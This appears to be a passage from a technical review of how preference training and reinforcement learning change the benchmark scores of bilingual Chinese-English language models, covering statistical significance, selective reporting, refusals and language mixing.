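| Checkpoints | Final SFT model; PPO model after 800 steps from that SFT model; both in 16-bit precision |
| Questions | GSM8K test set, all 1,319 |
| Prompt | Chat template, no examples, full text in an appendix |
| Decoding | Most probable token, limit of 1,024 tokens, same software version |
| Scoring | Written answer, published extraction script |
| Right answers | 791 before (59.97%), 780 after (59.14%) |
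| Change, with 95% paired interval | −0.8 points (−2.4 to +0.8) |
| Lost and gained answers | 63 lost, 52 gained |
| Cut off, refused, wrong language, unreadable | 3, 0, 0, 2 before; 5, 1, 4, 2 after |
| Answers that switch when the SFT model runs twice | 24 (1.8%) |
| Choice of checkpoint | Best of ten on 1,000 held-back training problems |
| Leakage check | Change on 500 newly written problems: −0.6 points |

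## How large the reported losses are

Most of the published losses are smaller than one point. Across five pairs of checkpoints from four families of bilingual models, the median change during preference training is −0.4 points on C-Eval, −0.2 on CMMLU, −0.1 on MMLU and +1.1 on GSM8K. MiniCPM lost about 2.5 points on each of the Chinese exams, C-Eval and CMMLU. The other four models lost at most 0.7 points on any of the four benchmarks. However, five pairs is a small sample, and each team chose what to measure and publish.

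Two of the pairs come from *InternLM2 Technical Report*. The others come from *MiniCPM* (Hu and colleagues, 2024), *MAP-Neo* (2024) and *Chinese Tiny LLM* (2024), which describes CT-LLM. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a partial comparison for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Two reports on models from outside China, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) and *EngGPT2* (2026), provide a recent contrast. Each cell below gives the change in points, then the two scores. A dash marks a missing figure.

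| Model | Method | Checkpoints compared | C-Eval | CMMLU | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Chat-7B | PPO with a next-token loss | SFT; release | −0.1 (60.9, 60.8) | −0.2 (63.2, 63.0) | −0.1 (63.8, 63.7) | +1.9 (68.8, 70.7) |
| InternLM2-Chat-20B | PPO with a next-token loss | SFT; release | −0.7 (63.7, 63.0) | −0.2 (65.3, 65.1) | 0.0 (66.5, 66.5) | +2.5 (77.1, 79.6) |
| MAP-Neo-7B | DPO in several rounds | SFT; release | +1.55 (55.42, 56.97) | −0.26 (55.27, 55.01) | 0.00 (58.28, 58.28) | +1.14 (72.02, 73.16) |
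| CT-LLM, 2B | DPO | SFT; DPO | −0.36 (41.54, 41.18) | +0.53 (41.48, 42.01) | −0.13 (39.95, 39.82) | −0.68 (19.18, 18.50) |
| MiniCPM-2.4B | DPO | SFT; DPO | −2.49 (51.13, 48.64) | −2.70 (51.07, 48.37) | −0.41 (53.46, 53.05) | −0.46 (53.83, 53.37) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | General reinforcement learning | Stage 3; stage 4 | – | – | −0.1 (91.0, 90.9)* | – |
| Qwen3-32B, non-thinking | General reinforcement learning | Stage 3; stage 4 | – | – | −1.0 (86.7, 85.7)* | – |
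| Evon | Reinforcement learning | SFT; step 40 | – | – | +9.47 (77.21, 86.68) | +8.56 (85.75, 94.31) |
| EngGPT2 | APO, a relative of DPO | SFT; APO | – | – | +2.3 (73.2, 75.5)* | – |

\* MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU.

Without counts of lost and gained answers, the standard error of a paired difference can only be estimated. As a rule of thumb, it is about that of a single score. For these models, that is roughly 0.4 points on MMLU, 0.5 on CMMLU, 1.3 on GSM8K, 0.4 on the C-Eval test split and 1.3 on the C-Eval validation split. Of the twenty changes in the first five rows, about one should exceed two standard errors by chance. MiniCPM's fall on CMMLU is nearly six standard errors, so it is certainly real. InternLM2-20B's gain on GSM8K is a little over two, so it is probably real. None of the five changes on MMLU is distinguishable from zero.

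### InternLM2 before and after PPO

InternLM2's developers, at Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners, tested the SFT model at two sizes, before and after three rounds of PPO. They updated the reward model during PPO, so the scores reflect only the combined effect of the three rounds. With the released weights of both versions, anyone can rerun the tests and count the answers that changed.

The 7B model lost 0.1 or 0.2 points on each of the three main exams. The 20B model lost nothing on MMLU, 0.2 points on CMMLU and 0.7 on C-Eval. The C-Eval drop is well within chance if the team used the validation split, and only about one and a half standard errors if it used the test split. The team concluded that its RLHF had little impact on exam performance, which is a fair reading of these three exams, though scores on its other tests changed more.

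| Test | Content | 7B, SFT to release | 20B, SFT to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | Official admission and qualification exams | 49.0 to 47.2 | 51.2 to 50.3 |
| GAOKAO-Bench | Chinese college entrance exam | 57.3 to 58.0 | 58.6 to 58.3 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 51.4 to 50.8 | 55.5 to 53.9 |
| NaturalQuestions | Factual questions from real users | 24.5 to 24.1 | 27.8 to 25.9 |
| C3 | Chinese reading comprehension | 91.7 to 91.5 | 93.5 to 93.5 |
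| RACE-High | English reading comprehension | 85.2 to 85.1 | 87.3 to 87.1 |
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | 60.9 to 61.2 | 66.9 to 68.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 23.2 to 23.6 | 31.9 to 32.4 |
| TheoremQA | University problems that need a theorem | 11.3 to 9.5 | 13.6 to 14.1 |
| MathBench, Chinese | Mathematics at several levels | 43.1 to 38.0 | 47.5 to 48.0 |
| MathBench, English | Mathematics at several levels | 40.1 to 42.3 | 50.6 to 48.5 |
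| HumanEval | Python programming | 61.6 to 59.2 | 67.1 to 67.7 |
| HumanEval-X | Programming in five languages | 43.9 to 41.7 | 42.0 to 39.8 |
| MBPP | Simple Python programming | 47.5 to 52.5 | 63.4 to 65.8 |

Reading comprehension hardly changed in either language. Factual recall fell at both model sizes, by up to 1.9 points in the larger model. In TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions the model has to produce a name or a date, while in an exam it only has to recognize the right option among four, so these two benchmarks may detect a slight loss of knowledge that the exams miss. But they also tend to give lower scores when the right name appears in a long sentence, so it isn't possible to tell from the scores alone whether the models lost knowledge or gave wordier answers.

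The largest loss is in Chinese mathematics, where the 7B model fell 5.1 points on the Chinese part of MathBench. MathBench has 3,709 questions, and if about half are in Chinese, the fall is more than four standard errors, far too much for chance. But the 20B model gained half a point there after the same kind of training, and on the English part the smaller model gained and the larger one lost. The 7B model's answers to Chinese mathematics questions did change, possibly only in format, but the loss isn't a regular effect of the method. Some of the other numbers mean little; for example, the 7B model's fall of 2.4 points on HumanEval is four problems out of 164.

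The InternLM2 team added a next-token loss on pretraining text to PPO to prevent forgetting, and it released the checkpoints that did best on its validation sets. If those sets resembled the public benchmarks, this selection also raised the published scores. On a test the size of GSM8K, picking the best of ten equally good checkpoints raises the score by about 1.2 points, roughly half of InternLM2's gain there. The results are therefore good evidence that a careful team can run PPO on a bilingual model with almost no loss in exam scores, but poor evidence about how PPO affects those scores without such precautions.

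### Three smaller models trained with DPO

In *MiniCPM*, the team trained the SFT model for one pass through the preference data, mainly UltraFeedback, an English dataset. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that a strong language model marks out of ten, rose from 6.89 to 7.25. However, the team observed that benchmark results were "slightly compromised" and, unusually, gave this loss a name, the alignment tax.

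The average over all eleven benchmarks fell slightly, from 52.33 to 51.60, but the Chinese exams fell further. The average of C-Eval and CMMLU dropped by 2.6 points, while the average of the other nine benchmarks dropped by 0.3. One of those nine, the English commonsense test HellaSwag, also lost 2.6 points, so the losses were not confined to Chinese. GSM8K and MATH each lost less than half a point, and the two programming tests gained about a point each. The team had added its own preference pairs for code and mathematics, so these results are consistent with training preserving the abilities that its data exercise, although one run without a comparison run can't prove it.

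A general change in answer format would not explain the result, because MMLU is multiple-choice like CMMLU and its score barely changed. A format change that affected only answers to Chinese prompts could still explain it.

*Chinese Tiny LLM* includes an independent test of MiniCPM's SFT model, which gives an idea of how much the test set-up matters. The model scored 51.0 on CMMLU, almost the same as the original 51.07, but 49.14 on C-Eval, compared with 51.13 originally. Most of MiniCPM's reported C-Eval loss would disappear if its DPO score were compared with this lower SFT score. The 49.14 could be a copying error, because MiniCPM's developers report the same C-Eval score for their smaller 1.2B model. Either way, the CMMLU result is the firmer evidence of a loss.

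CT-LLM is close to MiniCPM in size, with about 2 billion weights, and its developers also used DPO. Its scores on the four benchmarks changed by less than 0.7 points. The largest drop was on GSM8K, where it solved nine fewer problems out of 1,319. Its accuracy on a Chinese safety test, in which the model picks the more responsible of two answers, rose from 69.9% to 79.5%, so the training did change the model's behavior even though its benchmark scores stayed nearly flat.

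Two differences between the recipes could explain why CT-LLM kept its Chinese scores. Its preference data contained 183,000 Chinese pairs and 46,000 English ones. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, was a tenth of MiniCPM's (0.000001 against 0.00001). Because the recipes differ in both, the comparison can't show which mattered. CT-LLM's scores also had less room to fall, since it started at about 41% on the Chinese exams, where guessing scores 25%.

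*MAP-Neo* describes a bilingual model with 7.8 billion weights whose scores on the four benchmarks stayed level or rose during DPO, apart from an insignificant fall of 0.26 points on CMMLU. Its score fell much further on two other tests, from 38.77 to 27.09 on TriviaQA and from 44.58 to 25.20 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. These are by far the largest falls in any of the comparisons, and the four benchmarks alone would not have shown this alignment tax. The team's discussion of DPO mentions only the improvement on chat benchmarks.

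The scoring method probably explains much of this contrast. The team scored multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, and scored the others by parsing answers that the model wrote. Longer, chattier answers would therefore lower scores only on the second kind of test. SQuAD is the better evidence for this explanation because it supplies a passage that either contains the answer or lacks one, so forgetting facts about the world should not hurt a model much. InstructGPT also lost points on SQuAD. CT-LLM, which its developers tested in the same two ways, lost 3.8 points on SQuAD 2.0 while gaining slightly on TriviaQA.

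One could easily check this by searching MAP-Neo's written answers for the reference answer. If most of the answers marked wrong contain it, the model kept its knowledge but became wordy. That would still be a loss for a product that extracts short answers automatically. But DPO did not harm written output in general, since the same model rose from 34.1 to 45.1 on HumanEval, a gain of 18 problems.

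### Problems outside the exams in ChatGLM and DeepSeek

Hou and colleagues give the most concrete account of what a team may notice after RLHF. After SFT, ChatGLM gave its name when asked who it was, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant". It also produced invalid JSON. JSON is a structured text format that other software reads, and a single missing bracket can make it unusable, so this fault may break a product even when the answer inside is correct. The team suspected that the preference data covered such cases poorly and that the reward model was insensitive to such details. They give no error rates for either fault.

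The four usual benchmarks would not have shown either problem, and the team publishes no before-and-after scores on any of them. It used AlignBench instead, a set of 683 open-ended questions in Chinese. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10 using a reference answer. The table shows how scores changed after DPO for two sizes of ChatGLM and for DeepSeek-67B-Chat, an early DeepSeek model.

| AlignBench category | ChatGLM 6B, DPO | ChatGLM 6B, PPO | ChatGLM 32B, DPO | ChatGLM 32B, PPO | DeepSeek 67B, DPO |
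|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | +0.84 | +1.13 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.34 |
| Advanced Chinese | −0.57 | −0.09 | −0.21 | +0.35 | +0.95 |
| Fundamental language | −0.27 | +0.07 | +0.34 | +0.53 | +0.17 |
| Mathematics | +0.70 | +0.86 | +0.25 | −0.02 | +0.42 |
| Writing | +0.13 | +0.41 | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| Open questions | +0.74 | +0.29 | +1.21 | +1.05 | +0.24 |
| Role-play | +0.32 | −0.18 | +0.79 | +0.58 | +0.92 |
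| Logical reasoning | −0.21 | −0.12 | +0.18 | +0.60 | −0.38 |
| Overall | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.31 | +0.38 | +0.26 |

All five overall scores rose, but 11 of the 40 category scores fell. The biggest fall was in advanced Chinese for the 6B model under DPO, from 5.17 to 4.60. In the same run, mathematics rose from 2.71 to 3.41. In DeepSeek's model, by contrast, advanced Chinese improved more than any other category, and logical reasoning got worse.

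A single cell in the table is weak evidence, because a category has about 85 questions on average. If the marks for individual answers have a standard deviation of around three points, which seems plausible on a ten-point scale, the standard error of a category average is about 0.3. Most of the falls are smaller than that. Writing and open questions are the only categories that improve in all five columns.

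Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may also have favored longer answers. At 32B, the average answer grew from 306 tokens to 411 under DPO and 380 under PPO. At 6B, DPO lengthened the average answer from 255 tokens to 428, but PPO shortened it to 237 and still achieved the higher overall score. Length therefore can't explain all of the improvement.

Human raters also compared the 32B model after PPO with its SFT version on 400 Chinese instructions, 50 for each of eight kinds of task. In mathematics, the PPO model won 16% of the comparisons, lost 14% and tied 70%. In creative writing, it won 40% and lost 8%. The 32B model's mathematics score on AlignBench also barely changed, from 5.87 before PPO to 5.85 after. The team says this is because human preferences depend more on style and format than on careful reasoning, so the reward model gives little useful guidance in mathematics.

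A lack of gain is not a loss, but this kind of rating could easily miss a small loss because raters were free to call a tie unless one answer was clearly better. Raters can also favor presentation over accuracy. In knowledge tasks, they preferred the PPO model by 36% to 14%, while its AlignBench score for professional knowledge fell by 0.20. The two results may be compatible, since the questions were different and the fall is within the noise. Still, a team that wants to know whether its model forgot something needs questions with fixed answers.

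### Reinforcement learning in newer models

Qwen3-32B went through four stages of training after pretraining. The second was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In the third, the team fine-tuned the model to also answer without a long chain of reasoning, which they call non-thinking mode. The fourth was general reinforcement learning. It targeted instruction following, format and tool use as well as general quality, so it was broader than preference training in the narrow sense. *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores after stages two, three and four.

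| Benchmark, thinking mode | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, competition mathematics | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, expert science questions | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| ToolUse, an internal test | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

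The mathematics score fell by 2.4 points in total, including 1.9 in stage three, before general reinforcement learning began. A reader who compared only stages two and four would attribute most of the loss to the wrong stage. The programming score fell by 1.2 points in stage three and 1.5 in stage four. The team thinks that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skills, and says it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. This seems a reasonable choice, since the tool-use score rose by 15 points in stage four alone.

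The evidence for the loss in mathematics is weak because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, too few to detect a fall of two or three points reliably, even with repeated attempts at each one. In non-thinking mode, stage four raised the AIME'24 score from 28.5 to 31.0 and the GPQA-Diamond score from 50.4 to 54.6, but lowered the MMLU-Redux score by a point.

The two models from outside China improved on every benchmark. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, the Evon model gained more than eight points on both MMLU and GSM8K between its SFT checkpoint and step 40 of reinforcement learning. *EngGPT2* reports that its preference stage raised MMLU-Pro from 50.7 to 57.3 and AIME'26 from 53 to 70.

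Gains of this size on a knowledge test can't come mainly from new knowledge. Evon had to write out its MMLU answers, which were scored by exact match, so better reasoning and better formatting could both have helped. Results on XQuAD, an English reading test, suggest that formatting did help. Evon's exact-match score rose by 16.7 points, while a more lenient score that credits overlapping words rose by 11.7. After reinforcement training, the model apparently wrote answers closer in form to the reference answers, the reverse of what may have happened to MAP-Neo on SQuAD.

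Reinforcement learning can also raise a score by making a model more consistent. In one experiment, the Qwen team trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and code, which raised its AIME'24 score from 55.0 to 67.6. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0%. The model became more likely to solve a problem on the first try if it could already solve it sometimes. This kind of improvement is valuable to users, but it could hide a modest loss of knowledge.

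### What teams leave out

The Qwen team reports C-Eval scores for the finished Qwen3-32B of 87.3 in thinking mode and 83.3 without it, but leaves C-Eval out of its comparison of training stages. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published figures whether the model gained or lost Chinese knowledge during general reinforcement learning. The team may have left C-Eval out simply because it chose tests of what the new stage was meant to do.

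*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chat model in eight stages, explicitly limits each checkpoint's row of results to changes on the benchmarks that the stage targets. This is a sensible way to show that a stage works, but it can hide side effects. If a stage for tool use lowered the score on a Chinese exam, its row would show only the improvement in tool use. *EngGPT2* similarly presents its three benchmarks as a small, representative selection.

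Teams often collect more evidence about these losses than they publish. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang et al., 2024) describes saving the model at intervals during reinforcement learning and testing it on a separate set of questions for each kind of task. When one kind of task fell behind, the team changed that task's share of the training prompts. The report also describes a "seesaw effect" among fine-tuned checkpoints, in which an improvement in one field comes with a decline in another. These internal test results would be ideal evidence about the alignment tax, but the headline results compare finished models. For example, Baichuan's version of Llama-3-70B scored 74.5 on Arena-Hard, a test of responses to difficult user requests, against 46.6 for Meta's own chat version. This comparison shows which complete training recipe did better, but not how reinforcement learning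 changed the SFT model.

This kind of selection can greatly change how large the loss appears. Suppose that preference training lowers scores by one point on average, and that results vary between teams with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If only the teams with a smaller-than-average loss publish a comparison, half of the teams will publish, and their results will show an average gain of 0.2 points even though every published number is accurate.

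Picking the best checkpoint has a similar effect within a single team. A developer that sees C-Eval fall by four points will probably change the data or the learning rate, try again, and include only the successful run in the technical report. This hardly matters to someone choosing a released model, since they will use only the released weights. But a team planning its first run should expect larger losses in its early attempts than the table shows.

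Researchers who propose a remedy, by contrast, have an incentive to report large declines from plain training, because these make the remedy look better. Researchers at Fudan University, for instance, measured a fall on C-Eval under PPO while testing an added next-token loss. A new team can learn more about the risk from such a run without the remedy than from a polished release, if the researchers tuned it as carefully as the run with the remedy.

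## Whether Chinese and English fall by different amounts

Chinese and English scores usually seem to change by similar amounts during preference training. In four of the five comparisons of checkpoints before and after it, the changes on CMMLU and MMLU were within 0.7 points of each other. The exception was MiniCPM, which lost 2.7 points on CMMLU during DPO but only 0.4 on MMLU, so a team that watched only English benchmarks would have missed most of the damage. In one experiment, DPO on English data raised a Chinese mathematics score by almost 11 points. Chinese exam scores often fall further than English ones between a base model and the finished chat model, but preference training probably causes little of that difference.

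### Calculating the language gap

The language gap in the loss is the change on a Chinese benchmark minus the change on a comparable English one, between the same two checkpoints:

$$G = (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) - (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}})$$

Here $C$ is the Chinese score and $E$ the English one. For MiniCPM on CMMLU and MMLU,

$$G = (48.37 - 51.07) - (53.05 - 53.46) = -2.70 + 0.41 = -2.29$$

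The gap is the change in the Chinese score minus the change in the English score, so it can be negative even when the Chinese score rises. For example, if Chinese rises by one point and English by three, the gap is −2.

The two benchmarks contain different questions, so chance affects the two changes independently, and the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}_G = \sqrt{\text{SE}_C^2 + \text{SE}_E^2}$$

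where $\text{SE}_C$ and $\text{SE}_E$ are the paired standard errors of the two changes. With the rough values of 0.5 for CMMLU and 0.4 for MMLU, this gives 0.64, so MiniCPM's gap is 3.6 standard errors from zero. On the C-Eval validation split, where $\text{SE}_C$ is about 1.3, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4, and a gap of two and a half points could be chance.

| Preference training | CMMLU gap | C-Eval gap |
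|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Chat-7B | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| InternLM2-Chat-20B | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| MAP-Neo-7B | −0.26 | +1.55 |
| CT-LLM, 2B | +0.66 | −0.23 |
| MiniCPM-2.4B | −2.29 | −2.08 |

Both columns subtract the change on MMLU. On CMMLU, only MiniCPM's gap is distinguishable from zero.

The same fall in points is a larger relative loss when the starting score is closer to chance. Guessing scores 25%, so a model that starts at 65% in English and 35% in Chinese is 40 points above chance in English and 10 in Chinese. Losing four points in each language would remove 10% of its English margin over chance and 40% of its Chinese margin. MiniCPM started at similar levels in both languages, and measuring its losses this way does not narrow the gap between Chinese and English. It lost 10% of its margin on CMMLU and 1.4% on MMLU.

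A benchmark with the same questions in both languages gives a cleaner comparison. For each question, the team subtracts the change in the English result from the change in the Chinese result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the Chinese answer goes from right to wrong and the English result doesn't change, the difference is −1. The gap is the average of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is one percentage point if a fifth of the differences are plus or minus 1 and the rest are 0.

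### Seven models from base to chat

*InternLM2 Technical Report* scores the base and chat versions of seven bilingual models with the same evaluation software and five examples in each exam prompt. The table gives the change from base to chat and the resulting gaps. The last column compares the Chinese part of MathBench with the English part.

| Model | MMLU | CMMLU | C-Eval | CMMLU gap | C-Eval gap | MathBench gap |
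|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | −4.7 | −8.7 | −8.1 | −4.0 | −3.4 | −7.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | −3.0 | −6.5 | −2.9 | −3.5 | +0.1 | −4.8 |
| InternLM2-20B | −1.2 | −3.6 | −5.5 | −2.4 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| Qwen-7B | −2.6 | −4.6 | −3.3 | −2.0 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| InternLM2-7B | −2.1 | −3.3 | −5.0 | −1.2 | −2.9 | −7.8 |
| Qwen-14B | −1.2 | −2.0 | −0.3 | −0.8 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| Baichuan2-7B | −4.6 | −3.6 | −2.3 | +1.0 | +2.3 | −7.0 |
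| Average | −2.8 | −4.6 | −3.9 | −1.8 | −1.1 | −4.4 |

CMMLU fell further than MMLU in six of the seven models, but C-Eval did so in only four. If CMMLU and MMLU were equally likely to fall further, CMMLU would do so in six or more of seven models about 6% of the time. That figure assumes the models are independent, but they come from only four developers. MathBench gives the most consistent result. In four of the models both halves of the test improved, but the Chinese half never improved by more than the English one. Knowledge of China can hardly explain this, since the questions are about mathematics. The prompts contained up to four examples for the base models and up to eight for the chat models, which could have affected the two languages differently.

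None of this shows that preference training harms Chinese more than English, because the comparison also includes SFT. InternLM2's intermediate checkpoints suggest that SFT accounts for nearly all of its exam losses. During SFT, the 7B version lost 2.0 points on MMLU, 3.1 on CMMLU and 4.9 on C-Eval, and the 20B version lost 1.2, 3.4 and 4.8. PPO, which followed, changed none of these scores by more than 0.7 points. SFT therefore lowered C-Eval by 2.9 points more than MMLU at 7B and 3.6 points more at 20B. PPO left this gap unchanged at 7B and widened it by 0.7 points at 20B.

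Even the SFT losses depend on the starting point. The InternLM2 team released two pretrained versions of each size: InternLM2-Base, and InternLM2, which had further training on data meant to strengthen particular skills. The losses above are measured from the second. But the 7B SFT model's exam scores (63.8, 63.2 and 60.9) are almost identical to those of InternLM2-7B-Base (64.0, 63.0 and 60.7). If SFT started from that version, it barely changed these scores and caused no language gap. The weights are public, so one could check which version is closer to the SFT model. The same comparison of scores isn't possible at 20B, because the report lists the same five exam scores for the 20B Base model as for the 7B one, almost certainly a copying error.

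On MathBench, the gap arose at different training stages in the two model sizes. At 7B, it was −0.5 during SFT and −7.3 during PPO. At 20B, it was −4.9 during SFT and +2.6 during PPO. The 7B result is the clearest sign in these data of preference training hurting Chinese more than English, but the same kind of training produced a gap in the opposite direction at 20B.

Scoring may explain some of the remaining gap. On its reasoning and mathematics tests, the team scored base models on multiple-choice questions mainly by the probability they assigned to each option. Chat models usually have to write an answer. If the exams were scored the same way, each fall partly reflects the change in scoring method. A method that extracts answers less reliably from Chinese text would then produce a gap even if the models lost equal ability in both languages.

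Three models not built for Chinese provide a rough control. From base to chat, the CMMLU gap was −2.6 for Llama2-7B, −3.3 for Llama2-13B and −1.2 for Mixtral-8x7B. These gaps are about as large as those of the bilingual models, so the cause may be something common to most chat models, such as English-heavy fine-tuning data or the way the test parses written answers, rather than a weakness specific to bilingual training.

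### Qwen1.5 after DPO on English pairs

The closest thing to a controlled test is the plain DPO baseline in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes merging weights during training as a remedy. The researchers started from Qwen1.5 models that had been through SFT on instructions in several languages, and trained them on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, the English dataset that MiniCPM's developers also used. They did not test on C-Eval or CMMLU, but they did use Math23K, a set of Chinese arithmetic word problems, and a check on the language of the answers. The table gives scores before and after plain DPO.

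| Test | Questions | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,000 | 43.1 to 43.2 | 59.1 to 59.4 | 65.7 to 65.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 25.6 to 25.3 | 56.4 to 58.8 | 79.2 to 79.2 |
| Math23K | 250 | 44.8 to 42.4 | 70.8 to 81.6 | 64.0 to 64.4 |
| Answers in the right language | 244 | 58.6 to 61.9 | 75.0 to 71.7 | 41.8 to 41.4 |

The 7B Qwen model gained 2.4 points on GSM8K, which is about 1.8 standard errors and could be chance. On Math23K it solved 27 more problems out of 250, a gain of 10.8 points. That gain is 3.7 standard errors by the rule of thumb for paired scores, or 2.9 if we treat the two scores as independent. The gain was 8.4 points larger in Chinese than in English, with a standard error of about 3.2, so the difference is probably real.

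The size of the gain is less certain. The team sampled the Math23K answers instead of always taking the most probable token, and it chose the best of six learning rates, which tends to inflate the result. But other versions of the 7B run, which limited or averaged the weight changes, also gained between 4.8 and 7.6 points. The model may have become better at Chinese arithmetic, or just better at presenting answers in a form the scoring rule accepts. In either case there is no sign of damage. The 1.8B model solved six fewer Math23K problems, a difference well within chance.

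The language check consists of 113 translation requests and 131 open-ended questions, most of them in Chinese. An answer passes only if every token is in the right language, so an English brand name might be enough to fail it. After DPO, eight fewer answers passed at 7B, a fall of 3.3 points or 1.2 standard errors, while eight more passed at 1.8B. Lu and colleagues describe unexpected language mixing as a common side effect of RLHF, but their results with plain DPO neither confirm nor rule it out. A test would need about 1,350 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 3.3 points from 75%.

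The Qwen1.5-7B experiment shows that English preference data does not necessarily harm a model's Chinese. This is consistent with MiniCPM's result, because MiniCPM's scores fell mainly on the Chinese knowledge exams, not in mathematics, and the Qwen1.5 experiment tested knowledge only in English.

### Factual recall and refusals

He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chinese SimpleQA*, test factual recall in Chinese without giving the model options to choose from. They use 3,000 short questions, each with a single answer that does not change over time. A language model marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last category includes refusals and also incomplete answers that contradict nothing in the reference answer. The main score, the F-score, combines the share of all questions that the model gets right, $c$, with the share of attempted questions that it gets right, $a$:

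$$F = \frac{2ca}{c + a}$$

Baichuan2-7B got 12.5% of all the questions right and 16.0% of those it attempted, for an F-score of 14.0.

He et al. compared pretrained models with their aligned versions and found that most had lost a significant part of their score. The F-score of Baichuan2-7B fell by 47% and that of Baichuan2-13B by 28%. These must be relative falls, since a drop of 47 points would mean the 7B base model had scored about as high as GLM-4-Plus, one of the best models in the test. The aligned models' scores of 14.0 and 21.8 therefore imply base scores of about 26 and 30.

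These losses are much larger than any on the Chinese exams, and a team that cares about factual answers should take them seriously. But they combine the effects of SFT and RLHF, and without an English test of the same models, we can't tell from them whether Chinese and English fall by different amounts.

Some of the loss comes from models declining to answer. Baichuan2-7B did not attempt 22% of the questions and Baichuan2-13B did not attempt 25%, compared with 10% for Qwen2.5-7B and 3% for Yi-1.5-9B. If the Baichuan2 models had answered those questions as accurately as the rest, the 7B model's F-score would rise from 14.0 to 16.0, recovering about 2 of its 12 lost points. The 13B model's would rise from 21.8 to 25.4, recovering between 3 and 4 of its 8 or 9. Most of the 7B model's loss therefore remains, unless it declined many questions that it could have answered correctly.

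Declining to answer can also be an improvement. Claude-3.5-Sonnet left 27% of the questions unanswered and got only 46% right, against 59% for GPT-4o, but it was right more often when it did answer (64% to 60%). A team should report the shares of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions both before and after preference training. A model becomes more reliable if it starts declining questions it used to get wrong, but users lose correct answers if it declines ones it used to get right.

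Safety training could easily cause the second kind of change on Chinese questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, went through two stages of reinforcement learning (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey). The first used fixed rules to reward accuracy, format and consistent language. The second added reward models for helpfulness and safety. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that the finished model refuses some politically sensitive questions that models from outside China answer factually, a pattern the paper calls local censorship. Such refusals don't necessarily mean that a model is cautious in general. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rates the model's overall safety as moderate, comparable to that of GPT-4o.

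Refusals to answer questions about Chinese politics and modern history would lower a Chinese score more than an English one because Chinese benchmarks have more questions on these topics. Tests of the finished model cannot show which training stage introduced the refusals. To find out, a team would have to run the same Chinese questions before and after the safety stage and count the refusals by topic.

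### Language mixing under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can lead a bilingual model to mix languages when the reward depends only on the final answer, regardless of the language of the reasoning. If the model solves more problems when it reasons in English, training makes English reasoning more likely, even for Chinese prompts.

The best-known case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose developers skipped SFT and trained the base model with rewards for accuracy and format alone. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the model's output was hard to read and mixed languages, and DeepSeek intended R1's more elaborate training to fix both problems.

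A model can mix languages far more often when answering Chinese prompts than English ones. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested QwQ-32B-preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on the MATH500 problems in both languages. The model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to the Chinese prompts, with an average of about seven switches per problem, but in only 0.6% of its answers to the English ones. Longer chains of reasoning contained slightly more switching. These figures describe one finished model, so they do not show how much of the mixing reinforcement learning caused, but a check on English prompts alone would have missed almost all of it.

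Some of the switches were to English stock phrases such as "Final answer", which a rule for extracting answers from Chinese text could miss. An increase in language mixing can then be mistaken for a decline in the model's ability to do mathematics in Chinese.

The obvious remedy for language mixing is to reward the model for staying in the language of the prompt, but this can lower accuracy. In an invented example with Chinese prompts, the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.2 times the share of words in Chinese. When the model mixes Chinese and English equally, it solves 80% of the problems, for an average reward of 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90. When it reasons only in Chinese, it solves 75%, for an average of 0.75 + 0.20 = 0.95. Training therefore favors Chinese, and accuracy falls by five percentage points. With a weight below 0.1, mixing would earn the higher reward. In choosing the weight,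 the team decides how much accuracy to give up for readable answers, so it should measure both accuracy and readability.

How much accuracy is at stake depends on whether mixing languages helps. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, studied more than 80,000 reasoning traces. Correct answers were more common when the reasoning was mostly in English, when switches preserved the meaning and when the languages were more evenly mixed. Wrong answers were more common when the model switched very frequently. These are correlations, and hard problems might cause both the switching and the errors. Still, they suggest that a penalty on every foreign word could remove useful switches along with harmful ones.

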